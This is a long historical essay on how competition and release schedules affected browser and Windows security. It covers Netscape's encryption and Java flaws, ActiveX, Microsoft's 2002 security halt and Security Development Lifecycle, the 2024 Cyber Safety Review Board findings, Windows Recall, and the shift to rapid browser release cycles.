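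Netscape did respond quickly. Weinstein agreed within days that the code was insecure, and joked that once he had fixed it he could go back to working only 16 hours a day. By 25 September, according to Netscape's *Security Update news release* (1995), the company had hired outside experts to review the fix and had published the fix's source code so that anyone could check it. It released beta versions two days later. But Gutmann reports that on Windows the new code did not close some of the files it opened. A server that ran long enough eventually could not open any more files, and part of the process for collecting random data then failed without warning.

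Most people had the international version of Navigator, which had a separate weakness that pre-launch testing could not fix. US export rules limited its keys to 40 bits, and in August 1995 volunteers using spare time on many computers found a key in about 32 hours.

### Java in Navigator 2.0

Navigator 2.0 could run applets, which are small programs that a web page sends to the browser. They were written in Java, which Sun Microsystems had released in mid-1995. Applets made web pages much more useful, but they also meant that just visiting a page could start a stranger's program. Navigator was therefore supposed to keep applets away from the user's files and let them connect only to the computer they came from.

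Shortly after Navigator 2.0 came out, Drew Dean, Edward Felten and Dan Wallach of Princeton showed that an applet could get around the second rule. IEEE's *Java security not so hot?* (1996) dates their announcement to 18 February 1996. *Java Security* (Dean, Felten and Wallach, 1996) gives the full account.

Their attack used false addresses. Computers on the internet find each other by numerical address, and they get the address for a name such as example.com from a name server. The owner of a domain controls which addresses its name server gives out. Some names have more than one address, so when an applet tried to connect to a computer, Navigator looked up all the addresses for that computer and for the one the applet had come from. If any address was on both lists, Navigator allowed the connection.

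Suppose that an attacker's website has address 5 and that a company's internal mail server has address 9. (Real addresses are longer.) The attack then goes as follows:

1. An employee of the company visits the attacker's website, and the browser downloads an applet from address 5.
2. The applet asks to connect to trap.attacker.com.
3. Navigator asks the attacker's name server for the address of trap.attacker.com. The name server falsely gives two addresses, 9 and 5.
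4. Navigator sees that 5 is on both lists and allows the connection.
5. The applet connects to address 9.

The company's firewall blocks connections from outside, but it can't stop the applet, which is already running on a computer inside. The Princeton researchers built an applet that connected to another computer inside the firewall and then used an old hole in a mail program to run commands on it. Netscape and Sun issued patches, but the researchers then found a way for an applet to defeat Java's main protection, its rules about types of data, and this let applets make such connections again.

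Dean and colleagues were more worried about how Sun and Netscape had designed the system than about any one bug. Neither company had written down an exact security policy defining what an applet may and may not do. Without one, testers cannot say for certain whether the program is behaving correctly. Programmers also had to remember to request a security check before each dangerous operation, and if they forgot, the system allowed the operation. A safer design would refuse anything that nobody had explicitly approved. Many separate parts of the software had to work correctly for applets to be safe, so a mistake in any of them could make applets unsafe. The researchers expected people to keep finding flaws, and thought that the language and the system that ran it needed a significant redesign.

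If they were right, a longer test period would have removed some bugs but not the main problem. *Product-Development Practices That Work* also suggests that design matters. In its sample, the share of effort a project devoted to the software's overall structure explained more than 15% of the variation in quality. However, the sample was small, and the study measured quality relative to competing products, so a browser as insecure as its rivals could still have scored well.

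Pre-launch work did catch some Java flaws. HotJava, Sun's experimental browser, had let applets read certain files and learn the user's login name, and Netscape had blocked both. But at least one known fault remained in Navigator 2.0. An applet could send information to an outside computer by disguising it as a request to look up an address. The Princeton researchers had reported this to Sun in 1995, and Sun had said it would fix it. Launch pressure could explain why the fault remained, but so could an oversight, since two companies shared the work. Dean and colleagues don't show that anyone at Netscape chose to leave it in.

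### ActiveX and the shortcut flaw

Microsoft's rival to applets was ActiveX. An ActiveX control is software that a browser can install at a web page's request. Java was designed to confine applets, but O'Reilly's *ActiveX and Authenticode* explains that a control had unrestricted access to the computer once the user had installed it. This made controls more powerful than applets and much more dangerous.

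Microsoft relied on telling users who had made a control. Under Authenticode, which Microsoft (1996) announced that August, publishers digitally signed their programs so that the browser could show the publisher's name and check that nobody had altered the program since signing. But a signature does not show that a program is harmless. On 17 June 1996, programmer Fred McLain published a control called Exploder, which shut down Windows 95 and switched off some computers. In August he obtained a certificate, signed the control and put it back on his website.

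Microsoft's *What Is the Exploder Control and How Does It Relate to Authenticode?* (1996) concedes that Authenticode could not guarantee that users would never download malicious code. It argues that users would at least know whom to hold responsible, and that Internet Explorer 3.0 refused unsigned controls by default. It also criticizes Navigator 3.0 at length for lacking a signature system. In RISKS Digest (1997), Felten answered the argument about responsibility by writing that a malicious program that erases the disk also erases the evidence of which program did it.

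In January 1997 the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' group, demonstrated a more worrying control on live television. The control secretly added a payment to the list in Quicken, a personal finance program, so that it would go to the bank with the user's next payments, according to American Banker's *Internet Banking Hits Another Security Snag*. In response, Microsoft warned users to be careful about what they downloaded. In June Microsoft (1997) announced "security zones", which let companies set different rules for their own networks and for the public internet.

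Two months before Internet Explorer 3.0 came out, McLain demonstrated that ActiveX controls could do damage, so Microsoft did not need more testing to learn this. The danger came from a choice about what controls should be able to do. That choice fits Anderson's argument that a company competing for outside developers will avoid restricting them.

A flaw that students found in early 1997 looks more like something testers should have caught. Windows uses small files called shortcuts to open programs. Paul Greene, an engineering student in Massachusetts, discovered that when a user clicked on a web page's link to a shortcut, Internet Explorer would run the program without asking. *Internet Explorer Bug*, a notice by Greene and two friends that Aleph One (1997) forwarded, demonstrates this by opening the Windows calculator and creating and deleting a folder. The attack did not use ActiveX, and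 it worked even at the browser's highest security setting. Greene found the flaw while working on a class project, according to the Associated Press' *Whiz Kids Discover Bug*.

Microsoft had a patch ready within about a week. *Microsoft Internet Explorer Vulnerability* (Ritzen, 1997), a warning from a Dutch computer emergency team, recommended installing the patch or not using the browser. It also called the patch incomplete, because the browser now asked before opening a shortcut but users still could not tell whether the shortcut was safe. Microsoft soon replaced the patch with a second one, which made the browser ask before opening other risky kinds of file too and fixed two related flaws found at MIT and the University of Maryland.

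Microsoft could have tested for Greene's flaw by putting a shortcut on a web page and clicking it. Its larger staff evidently had not done this, or had not recognized the result as a danger. A shortcut that opens a program is working correctly in Windows, and it becomes dangerous only when a stranger can supply it. The student who found the Maryland flaw thought both problems probably came from Microsoft's effort to merge the browser with the Windows desktop. That effort was part of its competition with Netscape, so the rivalry may again have affected security through the browser's design.

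### Netscape's bug bounty

In October 1995, three weeks after the Berkeley students' announcement, Netscape offered to pay people who found faults in the betas of Navigator 2.0, with $1,000 for a severe security bug. *Netscape Offers Rewards To "Bug Catchers"* (Newsbytes, 1995) reports that the company believed this was the first contest of its kind. However, on 19 September Community ConneXion (1995), an internet provider in Berkeley, had already offered a reward to people who exposed flaws in software advertised as secure.

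Ordinary beta users seldom look for vulnerabilities, but Netscape's contest could attract some people who would, at a cost of about a few weeks of an engineer's pay. Netscape also included one of the betas with Java in the contest, so outsiders could attack Java, the riskiest new feature, before the final release.

But the rules limited how much the bounty could achieve. Netscape alone decided which bugs were severe. People who found other serious bugs went into a draw for 50 mugs and 50 polo shirts. The anonymous critique *Bugs Bounty??* (1995) calculated that all the mugs together cost about as much as one Netscape share, and that the top prize was worth fewer than 17 shares. The contest was also due to end when the final version of Navigator 2.0 came out, even though many more people would then be exposed to any remaining flaws. Netscape may have gone on paying, since Gutmann cites a May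 1996 notice titled "Another Netscape Bug US$1K". The bounty also gave nobody the power to delay the release, and the Princeton researchers' false-address attack still worked in the finished browser.

The practice of paying people to report bugs outlasted Netscape. In 2004 the Mozilla Foundation, which had taken over development of Netscape's browser code, offered $500 for each critical security bug reported (*Program harnesses power of the open source community to identify security vulnerabilities*, 2004).

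### How much was competition to blame?

Competition from Internet Explorer cannot explain the encryption flaw. Goldberg and Wagner broke Navigator 1.1, which Netscape released before Microsoft had a browser on the market. If Bidzos is right, Netscape turned down a security review even earlier, before version 1.0. It already had competitors selling browsers based on Mosaic, and it could already have been worried about Microsoft, but no document or interview links either concern to the refusal.

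Inexperience explains Netscape's early lack of discipline at least as well as competition does. The company was eight months old when it released Navigator 1.0. Many of its engineers had worked at established companies such as Silicon Graphics and Borland, but Netscape had no records from earlier projects to show how many bugs to expect or where to look for them. Between 1996 and 1998 it gave more of the planning to product managers, and Cusumano and Yoffie say it became more disciplined over time. This happened while competition with Microsoft was at its most intense, so competition alone probably did not determine how carefully Netscape worked.

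Microsoft was competing with Netscape for the same users, and Slivka said that his early Internet Explorer projects there had no budget limit. Microsoft's internet teams had shorter schedules than its other teams, but they partly made up for this with more code reviews and more outside reviews of their designs. In *Java Security* (1997), Balfanz, Felten and colleagues extended the Princeton study to Internet Explorer. They found significant flaws in all three browsers they examined and again blamed the way the companies had designed them. Internet Explorer 4.0 soon needed patches too, which Microsoft listed in *Security Patches for Internet Explorer*. So Netscape's shortage of testers probably doesn't explain most of its security problems. Competition could still be the cause, though, since both companies were racing to release browsers.

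A comparison within Netscape is more informative. Besides the browser, the company made server programs, which businesses used to run websites and email. Cusumano and Yoffie found that it took more care over these, spending up to nine months planning some of the new ones. Its server teams relied less on public betas and more on intensive trials with a few customers, and they were more reluctant to make large changes late in a project, because unstable servers would be hard to sell to businesses. Netscape competed with Microsoft in both markets. The obvious difference between them is that business customers insisted on reliability, while people who downloaded a browser cared more about new features.

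The server division had fewer testers per engineer than the browser division, with 80 testers for 200 engineers, or one for every 2.5, compared with one for every 2.2. Netscape seems to have tested its servers more thoroughly mainly through planning, time and better-chosen outside users. Although the servers were sold to businesses, Goldberg and Wagner suspected that the first ones had the same weakness in their keys as the browser's, and Netscape's update of September 1995 covered servers too.

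Other internet companies also treated quality as something to negotiate against features and release dates. In *How Internet software companies negotiate quality*, Baskerville, Levine and colleagues (2001) concluded that innovation and time to market worked against software quality, though they thought the big browser makers were dealing with the problem openly. *How Software Companies Cope with Internet Speed* (Pries-Heje, Baskerville and colleagues, 2004) compared ten companies in 2000 and 2002 and found that market conditions and lack of experience both affected how the companies developed software and regarded quality. This fits the Netscape record, in which the two causes are hard to separate.

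Competition improved the browsers in some ways. The judge in the antitrust case found that Internet Explorer's arrival gave Netscape "an incentive to improve Navigator's quality at a competitive rate", which Microsoft quoted in its defense. Users could easily see that a new browser was faster or had more features. They could also see Authenticode's messages, which Microsoft used to argue that its browser was safer than Navigator. But they could not see whether an expert had reviewed the code that chose the encryption keys, so neither company could expect to gain many users by paying for a review.

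## Why did Microsoft halt Windows development in 2002, and did the change last?

Microsoft stopped developing new Windows features for about two months in early 2002. Worms had shown its business customers how insecure its software was, and the company feared these customers would not trust its next products. It then adopted permanent rules that let a security team refuse to approve a release. The rules probably made its software safer, but Microsoft did not keep security a priority everywhere. In 2024 a US government board found Microsoft's security culture inadequate, and Microsoft postponed a new Windows feature, Recall, days before launch, after outsiders had shown how easily it would expose users' data.

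### Two worms and a warning from Gartner

A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. Moore and Shannon's *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (2001) found that the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours on 19 July 2001. All of them ran Microsoft's web server, Internet Information Server (IIS), without the necessary patch. The worm even infected Microsoft's own Windows Update site. Code Red did little damage to the machines, and its planned attack on the White House website was easy to block, but Moore and Shannon attributed this to luck. The worm could easily have corrupted people's data.

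Nimda followed in September. It spread by email, through shared folders and infected websites, and by attacking IIS directly, according to CERT/CC's *CERT Advisory CA-2001-26 Nimda Worm* (2001). John Pescatore of Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm, then told businesses hit by both worms to look for another web server immediately. The Register's *Ditch Microsoft IIS now, says Gartner* (2001) reports that he also advised them to hold off on IIS-dependent products for .NET, Microsoft's new platform for internet software, until Microsoft had "completely rewritten" the server.

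Gartner seldom told clients to avoid a particular product, according to eWeek's *Gartner Recommends Against Microsoft IIS*. The insurance underwriter J.S. Wurzler had already begun charging IIS users up to 15% more, based on security surveys at more than 400 companies. Microsoft replied that IIS was as secure as its competitors' servers and that customers who had installed all the patches had escaped Nimda. The point about patches had some merit, because Wurzler had found that administrators at firms using Windows changed jobs more often, so some of the extra risk may have come from the customers.

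Still, Microsoft's situation was unusual. Buyers normally can't tell how well a vendor has tested its software, which is why Anderson compared software to used cars. In this case a consultant and an insurer were telling them, and they could choose other web servers, so competition gave Microsoft a reason to test more.

### Two months without new features

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, told the company's full-time staff by email that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". In the email, which The Register printed in full in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), Gates gave a commercial reason: Microsoft had made its products attractive by adding features, but "all those great features won't matter unless customers trust our software". He was particularly worried about .NET. The Register suspected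 a "PR smokescreen", and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2002) wrote in his newsletter that he could not tell whether the email marked a real change or was a marketing tactic.

By then the plans were well advanced. Craig Mundie, a senior Microsoft executive, had persuaded Gates to make security one of four company-wide priorities, according to Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022). Late in 2001, the team building the core of .NET had stopped all other work until it was satisfied with the security. Microsoft's Glenn Pittaway told SecurityWeek that doing the same with Windows at first seemed "a ridiculous idea" because it was a "9,000-person supertanker".

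Steve Lipner, then Microsoft's director of security assurance, describes what happened next in Stevenson's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. In the last week of January, about four people trained 8,500 Windows staff in a room that held 950. On 1 February everyone stopped their normal work and started writing down how an attacker might get at each part of Windows. Then they reviewed the code, using a database to make sure that a named developer signed off on every file, and tried to break into the system. They gave top priority to the sample programs that came with Windows because outside developers copied them into their own products, even though the samples did not run as part of Windows.

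By the end of March, Microsoft staff had a list of vulnerabilities and design changes. Many of the changes limited the damage a flaw could do, such as turning off services that most customers didn't need and running others with fewer privileges. In *Gates Memo*, an email to customers in January 2003, Gates reported that half of all the bugs found in the Windows push had turned up during threat analysis, when staff considered what an attacker would want. Netscape and Microsoft had often neglected this work in the 1990s.

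Gates had expected the halt to last 30 days. According to InternetNews' *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing*, it took nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million, or about $12,000 for each of the 8,500 engineers. Microsoft's figures vary. In another of its accounts, more than 11,000 engineers stopped work, and Gates later wrote of ten weeks of training and analysis. The Office, SQL Server, Exchange and other product teams held similar halts of one to two months, mostly that spring and summer.

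Microsoft had hoped to ship the next version of Windows for servers by the end of 2001, but missed that date. On 28 February 2002 it moved the release from the first half of the year to the second, and gave the security work as one of the reasons, as Galli reported in *Security Initiative Delays .Net Server* (2002). In November it postponed the release again, to April 2003, according to BetaNews' *Microsoft Delays .NET Server, Ships 'Everett' Final Beta* (2002). A two-month halt can't account for the whole delay of some 16 months, and analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2002) suggested at the time that other development problems could be to blame. They also thought the delay would hurt Microsoft and its partners most, since they were counting on the new system to make customers upgrade. Microsoft therefore did accept some harm to its business for the sake of the security work, but probably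 less than the full delay suggests.

### The Security Development Lifecycle

Stopping thousands of people near the end of a project is an expensive and late way to find vulnerabilities. Redmond Channel Partner's *Managing Expectations on Trustworthy Computing* (2003) objects that the halt came two years into the development of the new server, so developers were checking code written before security became a priority. Microsoft's answer was the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which spreads the same work over the whole project. Lipner and Howard describe it in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005).

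The SDL starts with training. Everyone who developed software at Microsoft had to take a security course each year, because new graduates and many experienced engineers did not know how to write secure code. Michael Howard, who helped run the training in 2002, complains in *How Do They Do It?* that universities taught how security features such as firewalls worked, but not how to build ordinary features securely.

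When a project begins, a central security team assigns it an adviser, known inside Microsoft as a "security buddy". The adviser reviews the plans and stays with the project until release.

During design, the developers carry out threat modeling. For each part of the product, they list what needs protecting and every way of reaching it. Then they work out what an attacker could do, how likely that is and what would prevent it. In the invented photo-sharing app from the first section, the list would include private albums and the web addresses that lead to them. The developers would then have to consider what happens if a stranger guesses an address, months before a tester came across the problem. Lipner and Howard report that the security team considered threat modeling the most valuable part of the SDL. The developers also try to reduce the "attack surface", the amount of the product that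 an attacker can reach, for instance by switching off features that few people need.

While writing the program, developers run scanners over the code, fuzz it (feed it malformed input) and review it by hand. Each method catches errors that the others miss. Microsoft also banned some old programming functions that often led to buffer overruns. A buffer is a space in memory for incoming data. If a program sets aside a buffer for 32 characters and copies in 500 without checking, the extra characters overwrite whatever is stored next to the buffer. An attacker who chooses those characters carefully can take control of the program.

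The team holds another security push during beta testing, when it updates its threat models and again reviews the riskiest code, including code from earlier versions. Howard warns that a push cannot make up for neglecting security earlier in the project, and that reviewers do worse work when they have to read too much code too quickly.

The last stage before release is the Final Security Review. Members of the central team question the developers and look again at bugs the developers had decided were harmless. They also check whether flaws in older versions, or in competitors' products, exist in the new one. For major products, they try to break in, sometimes with the help of outside firms. Lipner and Howard don't consider this penetration testing a good way to find bugs. They argue that if it finds many, the earlier work was poor and the team should redo it.

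After release, Microsoft studies each reported vulnerability to see which test or tool should have caught it, and updates the SDL accordingly.

Chief executive Steve Ballmer made all this compulsory at a meeting that finished early. Lipner recalled in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that Ballmer said they were going to do it and wouldn't discuss it any more. The rule took effect on 1 July 2004. It covered software that handled personal data, connected to a network or was likely to be used in organizations. Howard estimated that this included about 90% of Microsoft's products.

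### Who could stop a release

The final review could block a release, and by 2012 Microsoft had set out the process in *Phase 5*, its rules for the release stage. If a product did not meet the requirements and its team could not agree on a compromise with the security adviser, the adviser could not approve it and the team could not ship it. The team then had to fix the problem or appeal to more senior managers. For an appeal, the adviser and the team wrote a joint report on the risk and the reasons for accepting it. The report normally went to the executive in charge of that business and the one responsible for security across the company.

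So an adviser could delay a release, but executives could overrule the adviser. This was a stronger check than Netscape's, where the executives who looked at the bug counts were also the ones in a hurry to ship. At Microsoft, the objection came from someone outside the product team, and managers who went ahead anyway left a written record. How well the check worked in practice depends on how often executives gave in to launch pressure and overruled advisers, which can't be determined from Microsoft's rules.

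Software could reach the public without meeting the security requirements in two other ways. An adviser could grant an exception if the risk seemed tolerable. The rules also required a product to meet the security requirements only before its final release, not before a public alpha or beta, although privacy had to be reviewed before any public release. A public beta could therefore expose many people to software that had not passed the company's main security check.

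### Did Windows and SQL Server become safer?

Microsoft's best evidence is a count of security bulletins, the notices it publishes when it patches vulnerabilities. Lipner and Howard count only bulletins in the two most serious categories, comparing the first year of Windows 2000, which predated the SDL, with the first year of Windows Server 2003, which went through most of it. eWeek gives the numbers as 62 and 24, a fall of about 61%. Lipner and Howard also report an improvement in the database program SQL Server 2000 when they compare the 24 months before and after a large update that included the results of its security push. The new version of IIS had only one bulletin in two years, for a component that was off by default.

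All these counts come from Microsoft, which also decided how serious each flaw was. Windows 2000 came out before Microsoft had a formal severity scale, so the company graded that version's bulletins afterwards. Bulletins also cover only the flaws that somebody has found, and that number depends on how many people are looking. More people were probably attacking Windows in 2003 than in 2000, which would make the improvement larger than it appears. The SQL Server comparison may instead overstate the improvement, because it follows one product as it gets older and researchers may have found the easiest flaws first. A comparison with a similar product that had no security push would have been useful, but Lipner and Howard don't offer one.

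They admit that the samples are small and the periods short, and call firm claims "premature", but still conclude that the SDL is effective. Howard later answered the question of whether it worked with "a resounding Yes!" and put the reduction in security defects at 50% to 60%. The cautious version is probably closer to the truth. A fall from 62 to 24 is too large to dismiss and is consistent with Microsoft having turned off many services, but it is less clear how much of the fall came from deeper testing.

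### Slammer and Blaster

On 25 January 2003, two days after Gates emailed customers about the company's progress, the Slammer worm struck SQL Server. The number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, according to CAIDA (2003), a research group that measures internet traffic. It infected at least 75,000 machines, and its effects included canceled flights and cash machine failures.

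Slammer is weak evidence of whether the new process worked, because it exploited a flaw in a version of SQL Server that Microsoft had released in 2000. It is better evidence against relying on patches, because tens of thousands of computers still didn't have the patch Microsoft had released about six months earlier.

The Blaster worm of August 2003 reflects worse on the security push. It exploited a buffer overrun in a part of Windows that lets programs on different computers communicate. Microsoft had published a patch on 16 July, and at least three groups had published code for attacking the flaw within a week, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Blaster Worm Exploits RPC DCOM Vulnerability* (2003). Bailey, Cooke and colleagues (2005) reported that the worm infected 100,000 or more systems, while Microsoft counted nearly 10 million, according to CRN's *Happy Anniversary MSBlast*.

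Most of the victims ran older versions of Windows, but the flaw was also in Windows Server 2003, which had gone on sale only that April. Berniker describes the flaw as the first critical vulnerability in the new system in *Worm Blasts Windows Users Worldwide* (2003). Microsoft had not found it despite the training, the code review of every file and the final security review.

Yet Blaster did not infect Windows Server 2003. After the push, Microsoft had built the system with a compiler option called /GS, which makes programs check for buffer overruns as they run. Microsoft's *Why Blaster did not infect Windows Server 2003* explains that when the worm attacked, the check detected the overrun and Windows shut down the affected service. Losing the service was a nuisance, but much better than an infection. Two months of searching had failed to find the bug, but /GS made it far less harmful while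 barely slowing programs down. Anderson had suggested in 2001 that better compilers might do more for security than more testing, and in this case he was right.

Opinions of the effort differ. In March 2004 the analyst Michael Cherry saw improvement but also "a lack of consistency" between product groups (*Conclusion*, 2004). Some of those groups had complained that the SDL was designed around Windows. Much later, Farrow wrote in *Musings* that the halt "didn't work" because customers still had to install patches all the time, even though worms had become rarer. That seems too harsh, since Lipner's stated aim was fewer and less serious patches, and Microsoft's total number of bulletins fell from 72 in 2002 to 45 in 2004. Microsoft also kept using the SDL after the emergency, and two decades later still described it as a strategic investment in security.

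### The 2024 findings on Microsoft's culture

A company can keep its security process while giving security less priority. In 2023 hackers linked to China read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They had obtained a digital key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge proof that they had logged in. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, found in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. It called the company's security culture "inadequate" and concluded that Microsoft had drifted away from Gates's memo.

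Pre-launch testing would probably not have helped here, because the failure was in how Microsoft ran the service. The key was still valid because Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys after a replacement caused an outage in 2021. The board also found that other large cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. Those companies were competing for the same customers, so it is hard to blame competition alone.

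In June 2024 the news organization ProPublica reported a case in which rivalry seems to have mattered more. Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft employee, said that in 2016 he found a weakness in a program that companies used to log staff in to cloud services. An attacker who had already broken into a company's network could use the weakness to impersonate employees. Harris wanted to warn customers and suggest a temporary workaround. By his account, managers refused because a warning could lose Microsoft government cloud contracts and help a competitor. Russian hackers later used the weakness against US agencies in the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in December 2020. Microsoft replied that protecting customers was its highest priority, that it had reviewed the issue several times and that its assessment matched the industry consensus.

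If Harris is right, Microsoft knew of a specific problem and did not fix it, partly for competitive reasons. That is close to the best kind of evidence, although ProPublica relied heavily on the memories of Harris and his former colleagues. The product was already on sale, so the case shows competition delaying a fix and a warning, not shortening a test.

Microsoft had started a new security program, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. On 3 May 2024, a month after the board published its report, chief executive Satya Nadella told staff that if security conflicted with another priority, "your answer is clear: Do security." He said this would sometimes mean putting security ahead of new features. Gates had given almost the same instruction 22 years earlier. This time Microsoft also tied part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security.

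### Windows Recall

Seventeen days after Nadella's message, Microsoft announced Recall, a feature that would take a screenshot every few seconds and let the user search everything that had appeared on the screen. It was due on 18 June 2024 with a new line of laptops from Microsoft and other manufacturers, and would be on by default.

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who had worked at Microsoft, tried Recall before its launch and found that it kept the text from its screenshots in an ordinary database, which other software running on the user's account could read. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a tool that extracted the contents. A malicious program on the computer could therefore have copied months of messages and other private information at once.

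On 7 June Microsoft promised to leave Recall off unless the user turned it on, to require a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and to encrypt the database. Six days later it withdrew Recall from the launch so that members of its Windows Insider beta program could test it first. In September it described a redesign that processed the data in a protected area of memory, and said an outside company had tested the security. Insiders received Recall in November 2024, and Microsoft began releasing it to other owners of the new laptops in April 2025, ten months late.

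Finding what Beaumont found only required asking where the data was and who could read it, which are questions threat modeling is meant to answer. Microsoft has not fully explained whether its reviewers missed the problem or reported it and managers accepted the risk. The launch date may have played a part, since the laptops were going on sale whether or not Recall was ready. Microsoft was also eager to sell AI features, having launched its Bing chatbot the year before. But no known document shows that it cut the review short to beat a rival.

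Nadella's instruction did not prevent Recall's original design, though it may have made it easier to postpone the release. In the week Recall came out, Microsoft reported that five of the Secure Future Initiative's 28 objectives were nearly complete and that it had made significant progress on another 11. It had earlier said the initiative involved the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers, about four times the number who stopped work on Windows in 2002.

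## Do faster release cycles mean less testing?

A shorter release cycle does not have to mean less testing, because a browser version can spend months in testing even if a new one comes out every few weeks. Google moved Chrome to a six-week cycle in 2010. Mozilla did the same with Firefox in 2011, partly because Chrome was taking its users, according to *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2012). This approach, called rapid release, means releasing small new versions on a fixed cycle of weeks instead of large ones every year or more. Rapid release narrowed the testing of each Firefox version, but researchers found no clear rise in crashes or known vulnerabilities. However, they could only count faults that somebody had found, and AI models found hundreds more in 2026.

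### How a change reaches users

Under Mozilla's 2011 system, developers added each change to a test version called Nightly. Every six weeks, Nightly became the new Aurora, Aurora became the new Beta, and Beta became the version everybody got. *Understanding the impact of rapid releases on software quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2014) puts the number of users at roughly 100,000 for Nightly, a million for Aurora, 10 million for Beta and more than 100 million for the finished browser. A fault that affects one user in a million would probably go unnoticed in Nightly but affect about ten people in Beta. Chrome works in much the same way, with test versions called Canary, Dev and Beta. As with Netscape's betas in the 1990s, anyone can download these versions, so much of the testing happens in public.

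Under rapid release, a change to Firefox took 12 to 18 weeks to get through pre-release testing, depending on how early in Nightly's six weeks it arrived. *Moving Targets* (Clark, Collis and colleagues, 2014) reports that before 2011, a version could spend up to a year in alpha testing and another year in beta. Rapid release left much less time to test each version, but each version also contained much less new material.

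If a feature was not ready when its version moved to the next stage, Mozilla switched it off and left it for the next version. When releases are frequent, this can reduce the pressure to rush, because the wait is short. Suppose a feature is worth $10,000 a week to a company and needs one more week of testing when its version closes. If the company releases once a year, waiting for the next version costs $520,000, and managers will be tempted to skip the extra testing. Waiting costs $60,000 if the company releases every six weeks and $20,000 if it releases every two weeks.

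Jesse Ruderman of Mozilla described this effect in *Rapid releases and security* (2011). Developers felt less pressure to push half-finished features in just before a deadline. Security reviews happened earlier and more regularly, so reviewers no longer risked having to do twenty in a month. The security team's requests to hold a feature back also caused less controversy, because the delay was only six weeks. Competition with Chrome had thus helped push Mozilla into a system that put less launch pressure on each feature and made features easier to hold back.

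The faster release cycle also got better defenses to users sooner. Mozilla had been the first browser maker to write a fix for a flaw that let websites learn which pages a user had visited, but several competitors shipped their fixes first because Firefox 4 took so long to come out.

Ruderman's main worry was that testing security fixes in public could reveal the flaws they fixed. Mozilla kept reports of vulnerabilities private until it had shipped a fix, but it put the fix itself into public code so that volunteers could test it. An attacker could work out the flaw from the fix and use it against everyone who still had the old version. Testing these fixes for longer therefore left users exposed for longer. Ruderman suggested holding them back until three weeks before a release and then giving them one week in each test version. He thought rapid release had helped security overall, though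 he was judging his own employer's decision only a few months after it took effect.

### The two-week cycles of 2026

Firefox moved to a four-week release cycle in 2020, and Chrome followed in 2021. Kothari and Or (2019) announced the Firefox change in *Moving Firefox to a faster 4-week release cycle*. Both browsers now release every two weeks, Firefox since 1 September 2026 and Chrome since 8 September. Organizations that want fewer changes can use an extended version of Chrome with an eight-week cycle.

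When Chrome moved from a four-week release cycle to a two-week one, its testing time fell by less than half. *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) gives the planned dates for Chrome 153 under both schedules. The new schedule cuts the time between splitting the version off from ongoing development and releasing it to everyone from 29 days to 22. Google took the whole week from the beta testing it does before preparing the final version, cutting that stage from 13 days to 6. It kept the next stage, an early release to a small share of users, at 13 days. Chrome therefore now depends more on staged release and less on beta testing. Changes also wait at most two weeks for the split instead of four, so people using the earliest test versions have less time to try them.

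Mozilla announced its two-week cycle in July, four months after Google, and called it an experiment (Brinkmann, 2026). This looks like another response to Chrome, but Mozilla also made the change because it was already shipping many unscheduled fixes between versions, up to six times for Firefox 152, according to its *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026). The company does not plan to ship twice as many features. It expects its support volunteers to be busier, because questions typically rise by 30% in the first ten days after a release, many of them about crashes, lost data or buttons that have moved.

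Developers still "uplift" some changes, adding them to a version that is already further along in testing, so those changes miss part of the testing. Mozilla expects the shorter wait to reduce the pressure to do this, according to Linuxiac's *Firefox to Test a Two-Week Release Cycle Starting in September*.

Mozilla had also dropped its "soft freeze" in February 2026. This was a period near the end of each cycle when developers were supposed to be careful about adding changes to Nightly. VanderMeulen (2026), in *Nightly soft freeze discontinuation and updated Beta schedule starting with Firefox 149*, explains that developers took the freeze more strictly than Mozilla intended and held back changes for too long. Mozilla said it would instead remove changes from Beta if they caused problems. That works well for faults that show up within days, but vulnerabilities usually take longer to show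 up.

### Testing, crashes and vulnerabilities after 2011

In *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (2015), Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues analyzed more than 300,000 runs of Mozilla's mostly manual tests from 2006 to 2012. Testers ran the whole set of tests under the old release cycle. After Mozilla switched to faster releases, they ran a narrower set for each version and tested more intensively, concentrating on the riskiest features. Mozilla also found it harder to keep a large community of volunteer testers and relied more on contractors.

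Mozilla covered less in its testing but put more effort into what it still covered. Mäntylä's earlier experiment, in which hurried testers found more defects per hour, suggests this could be a reasonable trade-off. But the number of test runs doesn't show how many faults the dropped tests would have caught. The study also leaves out most of Mozilla's automated tests, thousands of which run whenever a developer adds a change.

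Khomh and colleagues compared what users experienced in Firefox 3.6 and 4, the last versions on the old cycle, with versions 5 to 9. They found no statistically significant difference in crashes per day or in crash-related bugs reported per day after release. Developers fixed bugs faster on the new cycle, but Khomh and colleagues' extended study found that developers fixed a smaller share of them because they passed the harder ones on to later versions.

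The rapid versions did worse in one respect. When Firefox crashed, it had typically been running for 6 minutes, compared with 11 minutes for the older versions. Rapid release may not have been the cause. One Mozilla engineer told the researchers that the drop came around the time of Firefox 4, which was still on the old cycle, and probably had other causes. Another suspected that Mozilla was having trouble combining the work of about 30 separate projects.

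With only five rapid versions, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in quality. Crash rates are also a rough measure of quality. Robert Kaiser, who monitored Firefox's crashes, called the rates "shaky" in a comment on Ruderman's *Rapid releases and crashes*, because they depend partly on things like how much malware is around. A browser that rarely crashes can still have many vulnerabilities.

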